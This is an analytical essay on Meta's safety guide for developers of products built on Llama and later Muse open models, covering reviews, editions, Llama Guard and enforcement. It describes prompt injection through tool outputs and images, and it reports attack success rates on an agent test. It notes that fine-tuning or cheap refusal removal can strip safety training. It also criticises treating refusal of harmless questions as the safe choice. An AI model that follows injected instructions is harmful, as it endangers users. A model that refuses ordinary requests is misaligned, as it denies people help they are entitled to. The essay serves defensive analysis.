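New America, a think tank in Washington, reviewed the guide itself on 6 November. It worried about how much Meta trusted developers and found the guide "somewhat frustratingly inspecific". It wanted Meta to work through hypothetical products to show how a team might handle the problems, and either to make the guide more technical or to point readers more clearly to the technical documents. The request for worked examples is the stronger complaint, since a team new to language models has little else to copy from. Meta refers readers to the research paper several times but rarely says what to look for there.

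New America nevertheless accepted Meta's basic approach, which was to ask developers to imagine how people might abuse their products, attempt that abuse in testing and guard against it. "It is a lot to ask, but it is not too much", New America concluded, because so many security flaws come from developers who paid too little attention to abuse. That is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't show that developers will do the work or that a small firm has the resources to.

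The review's most useful suggestion was for developers to define their product narrowly. Its example was a chatbot that compares colleges for prospective students. If the developers train it on college data and have it refuse everything else, they no longer need to think about whether it will explain how to make chlorine gas. The guide gives very little space to choosing a use, so Meta missed an easy precaution. The college chatbot would still need a reliable way to recognise off-topic questions, and the advice cannot help a firm whose product is meant to answer anything.

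New America was sympathetic to open models. It argued that efforts to limit their abuse will look different from those for closed models but can be just as effective. Its complaint that the guide was vague is therefore hard to attribute to hostility towards open release.

### The defence of openness

Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* the day before the summit opened. More than 1,800 people eventually signed it, including Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta and David Morar of New America's Open Technology Institute. The signatories call the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst." They argue that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that rushed regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

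Few of Meta's critics held quite that view. Seger and colleagues wanted to restrict some highly capable models, and the UK government had praised openness where risks were low. The statement also gives no examples for its claim about safety, and its signatories say they disagree about how to manage and release open models. Because it argues for openness in general, it is weak support for what Meta did with Llama 2. Mozilla and the other signatories concede that "ill-equipped developers" may deploy open models, and those are the people Meta wrote the guide for. They rightly answer that proprietary technology has the same problem, but a company that runs its own model can at least cut off a careless customer.

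*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, offers a defence closer to Meta's own. It favours regulating high-risk applications of AI, so that those most responsible are directly liable, and requiring disclosure so that people who use a model have the information they need. The guide similarly has Meta supply information and developers answer for their products, but the essay would make the developers' responsibility legally enforceable. Liability would give a bank a strong reason to test its assistant but do less to deter someone who misuses a model anonymously.

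Meta had only its licence to control what those people did, and the UK government had suggested that open developers could try to enforce their licences. A year after the summit, Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* accepted that the benefits of releasing weights might outweigh the downsides, but accused Meta of pretending to have control that it lacked. Reuters had just reported that the Chinese military had built tools on Llama, and Meta had replied that such use was unauthorised. Transformer asked Meta how it enforced its terms and how often. Meta did not answer, and the reporter found no public case of enforcement.

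## Later editions, and whether developers followed the guide

Meta published a second edition of the guide within about a month and at least three more by the end of September 2024, each alongside a new model. A renamed version followed in 2025. Meta reused most of the text each time, but over the successive editions it supplied more of the safeguards itself and also kept adding to the work it expected of developers.

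| Edition | New safeguards from Meta | New work for developers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, Code Llama | None | Testing for malware and insecure code |
| April 2024, Llama 3 | Llama Guard 2 | Balancing safety against helpfulness |
| July 2024, Llama 3.1 | Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard, Code Shield | Vetting outside tools, checking language support |
| September 2024, Llama 3.2 | Llama Guard for images | Blocking illegal images, protecting people in photographs |
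| 2025, Llama 4 | An updated Llama Guard | Precautions for agents and reasoning |

### Code Llama and malware

Meta released the August 2023 edition alongside Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on programming code. Meta added three pages at the end and seems to have changed little else. One page in the middle still has the July date.

The new pages partly fill the first edition's gap on cyberattacks. Meta now wrote that models for code should avoid producing malware, and told developers to test for malware and for security holes that the model writes into code by accident. The accidental holes are probably the more likely problem for an honest firm. Meta suggested having specialists judge whether the model makes malicious code easier to write than it already is with "resources already publicly available on the Internet". That is a fair standard, because refusing to repeat what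 anyone can find in seconds with a search engine protects nobody. Meta still gave no advice on biological or chemical weapons.

### From "need" to "more power"

Meta changed how it described developers' responsibility when it released Llama 3 in April 2024. In 2023 it had compared developers who use open models to itself. Meta was adding safety measures to its own products, and it said these developers "will similarly need to ensure" that theirs are safe. In the new edition, Meta wrote that developers "will have more power to ensure" safety, and that Llama belongs to a system that "puts the developer in the driver seat".

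Meta also cut a sentence from its opening letter that told developers to take the risks seriously and "put in place appropriate risk-management processes". The remaining advice, that an internal risk assessment "can help", is weaker.

Meta's *Responsible AI* argues that developers can make their products safer when they have more power to customise them. A bank, for example, does know its customers better than Meta does. But the same power lets developers remove protections, and a manager who reads about what developers can do, rather than what they need to do, has less reason to pay for testing. The change in wording matters less than it may seem, because neither version was binding and Meta kept the statement that developers "are responsible for assessing risks" through September 2024.

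Moving the advice on content policies was more useful. The 2023 guide made writing a policy the first step of fine-tuning. Meta now put this advice in the earlier stage, where developers choose a use, so a bank that never fine-tunes a model still sees it. Meta also pointed newcomers to a ready-made list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The list includes chemical and biological weapons, so developers now had an indirect prompt to think about them.

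The move left three fine-tuning steps instead of four, but Meta still referred readers to "step four" for red teaming and had not corrected this by September.

### Safety against helpfulness

The April edition adds a passage on what Meta calls "alignment-helpfulness trade-offs", which arise because filters miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Meta's example is a product with a rule against helping with scams, where a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works. The model can refuse, which Meta calls "arguably the most aligned, least helpful option", or it can explain in full. A stricter filter is also more likely to block someone who asks how to prevent identity theft. Meta concludes that avoiding the trade-off is "probably impossible" and leaves the balance to each developer.

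New America had asked Meta for worked examples five months earlier, and this short one is the closest Meta came to providing them. It is a poor example to copy, because a rule against helping scammers does not forbid explaining scams, and people who understand how a Ponzi scheme works are harder to cheat. A bank that treated refusal as the safe choice would turn away the customers who most need its help.

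Meta also overstates the trade-off when it writes that errors "necessarily" make a model either less helpful or less aligned. The trade-off does hold when a team changes the settings of a single classifier. But in the earlier example of the bank's assistant, better fine-tuning cut missed replies by 90% and blocked hardly any more good ones. A team that believes the trade-off is fixed may keep adjusting the filter when it should be improving the model.

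### Llama Guard

In the 2023 editions, Meta left developers to find or build their own classifier. The August list of resources included Microsoft's filters, a list of offensive words and a research classifier for sensitive topics. Meta released its own classifier, Llama Guard, that December. In April 2024, it recommended the second version of Llama Guard to anyone using the pretrained Llama 3.

Llama Guard is itself a language model, trained to judge text instead of answering it. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes the fourth version, which has 12 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text. In the bank's assistant, it would work like this:

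1. A customer's message goes to Llama Guard, which labels it safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists the categories of harm involved.
2. If the message passes, the main model drafts a reply.
3. Llama Guard labels the draft in the same way.
4. The bank's software sends the reply, blocks it or hands the conversation to an employee, according to rules that the bank has written.

For a small firm, this tool is probably the most valuable part of the later editions, because the firm can download the hardest piece of engineering instead of building it. A bank still has to use its own judgement, since a general classifier would probably pass a reply that misquotes a fee but contains no hate speech or weapons content. Meta (2025) calls the tool customizable, but a bank that adapts it has to test it again.

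Checking both the message and the reply also gives Llama Guard two chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages and 2% of harmless replies, and the mistakes were independent, it would interrupt nearly 4% of harmless exchanges. These rates are hypothetical, but a bank could measure its own in an afternoon with a few thousand old conversations.

In July 2024, Meta said that implementations of Llama 3.1 would come with a "default safety configuration" that developers could change. People are generally more likely to keep a safeguard that is already on than to install one, so this may have done more good than further advice. It did nothing to stop a fraudster from running the weights without filters.

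### Tools, languages and images

Llama 3.1 could also use tools. When a bank customer reports a lost card, for example, the model can write a structured request that tells the bank's software to freeze the card. Meta made developers responsible for connecting the model to such tools and for vetting any outside service. It warned that a tool can return text that manipulates the model, and that the model can send a harmful query to a tool. Prompt Guard, another classifier, is designed to detect such manipulation.

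Meta narrowed its general statement of purpose just before the arrival of models that can take actions, which the new wording suited least. In the July 2023 edition, the aim was that AI should not produce "undue harm". From April 2024, it was that AI should not produce "content that could cause harm". That wording does not cover an assistant that freezes the wrong customer's card, because the assistant has produced no harmful content.

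The July 2024 advice on languages was firmer than almost anything in the first edition. Developers "must ensure" that the model fully supports a language, in both performance and safety, before using that language. Llama 3.1 supported eight languages. Meta also recommended filters that block all other languages, which solves the problem of a London bank whose customers speak dozens of them. A misprint in both the July and September editions says that the languages to block "might now be adequately safety tuned", where Meta must have meant "not".

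In September 2024, Llama 3.2 added models that could interpret images. Meta told developers they were responsible for extra filters against illegal images. It also told them to restrict images and questions that would reveal someone's identity, health or other private details, unless they had a legal right to reveal them. A bank that wanted customers to photograph their passports, for example, would need to establish that right before launch. Meta also warned that attackers can hide written instructions in an image.

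The guide released with Llama 4 in 2025 drops the word "responsible" from its title and is now called "Developer Use Guide: AI Protections", according to Meta's *Llama Protections*. On the guide's web page, Meta lists new advice on reasoning and on agents, which are systems that carry out a task over several steps. Meta's *Developer use guide resources* still includes the old advice on content policies.

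### The Muse models

Meta has since moved from Llama to a family of models called Muse. In August 2026, Meta still offered the Developer Use Guide, listing it under "Safety" on its developer site, in the same menu as Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer. The menu doesn't show whether Meta had revised the guide for Muse.

Two Muse models have open weights. One is Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Llama 2 at least came with a contract that banned using it for weapons and fraud.

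The safety advice for Glimmer is in its model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. Meta tells developers to add guardrails around the model, test it for their own applications and languages, and build their own test sets. It also recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action. A bank could apply that rule to payments immediately, and it is more concrete than most of the 2023 guide. Meta doesn't mention the Developer Use Guide or Llama Guard in the card.

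Meta also gives developers results from Siren AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents. Attackers succeeded against Glimmer 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for a similar Gemma model and 40.3% for a Qwen model. From these results, a bank would know not to let Glimmer move money unsupervised.

The second open model is far larger, with 816 billion parameters, and runs on two desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), dated 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights are open, and says it met the release thresholds in the company's framework for the most severe risks. Meta's announcement does not mention the Developer Use Guide. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse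 Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

Meta has therefore taken on more of the work on extreme risks, but still leaves the risks of particular products to developers. However, its release of Muse Spark Open includes support for fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's safety training even when the fine-tuning data is harmless.

This is awkward for a guide built around fine-tuning. Through September 2024, Meta told developers that fine-tuning "introduces additional layers of safety mitigations". Fine-tuning can add safeguards, but a bank that trains its assistant on old customer chats may also remove some without noticing. The bank should repeat its general safety tests after every round of training, including tests on subjects unrelated to banking. It also has good reason to run a separate classifier such as Llama Guard, because retraining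 the assistant doesn't change the classifier.

### What Meta can find out

Little is known about whether developers followed any of this advice, and Meta is poorly placed to find out. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see what people do with downloaded Llama models unless they share it. Meta can count downloads, and Hugging Face showed 136,783 in a month for one set of Glimmer files, but download counts don't show whether anyone tested the product afterwards.

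Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on what they disclose about their models. In May 2024 it gave Llama 2 a point for the guide, but none for disclosing how Meta enforced its usage policy, how it monitored use, or what feedback it had received. The index also recorded that people who download Llama 2 send Meta no usage data. The point for the guide shows only that Meta had published guidance. Meta may have enforced its policy without disclosing how, though the missing points are consistent with the lack of any public case of enforcement.

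Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, from December 2025, lists Meta AI, Instagram and Facebook as sources of usage data in Llama 4's training. All three are Meta's own services, not products other companies built on Llama.

One company, Meta itself, says it followed the guide's "main steps" when it built its chatbot, Meta AI. This is mild evidence that the steps are workable, at least for a firm with Meta's money and staff, but it is not evidence about whether a team of five could follow them.

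Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments does not settle whether developers followed the guide either, because they scored only the companies that had signed, and most downstream developers had not. They recommended that future commitments address AI supply chains, in which a model passes through several companies before it reaches a user. Otherwise, Meta could meet all its commitments even if the last company in the chain had made none.

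Meta could have learned more through its licence. Llama 4's terms require developers to display "Built with Llama" prominently on a product's website, interface or documentation. Meta specifies that a mention on the last page of a four-page article is not prominent enough, but it has never been as exact about what counts as enough testing. The label makes these products easier to find, so researchers could collect a sample, try the same harmful prompts on each, and ask the makers what they had tested.

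### Whether developers see the work as theirs

Research on developers in general gives some reason to doubt that they followed the guide. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their power, skills or job, and they tended to assign such work to whoever came before or after them in the chain. Meta's division of labour fails if developers do the same and assume that Meta has already dealt with safety. But 27 interviews cannot show how common the attitude is, and the study came out before Llama 2.

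Documentation is patchy too. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that people who published models filled in the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Some of them surely ran tests and never wrote them up, and the cards describe models, not finished products. Still, a bank that uses someone else's fine-tuned model will often be unable to tell what anyone tested.

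Neither study tested Meta's guide. No published study seems to have compared developers who used it with those who did not, so whether it made products safer is unknown.

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibilities in a similar way, but its rules are legally binding. The maker of a general-purpose model must usually document it and tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limits, though some open-source models are exempt. Those companies are responsible for their own products. For example, they must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, which Meta only recommends. A company that modifies a model heavily enough also takes on the model maker's duties, but only for its own changes. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the usual threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. For the whole Llama 2 family, that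 would be about 1.1 million chip-hours, far more than a bank would use for fine-tuning. Removing a model's refusals also takes far less computing than that, so a person could do it and publish the result without taking on a model maker's duties.
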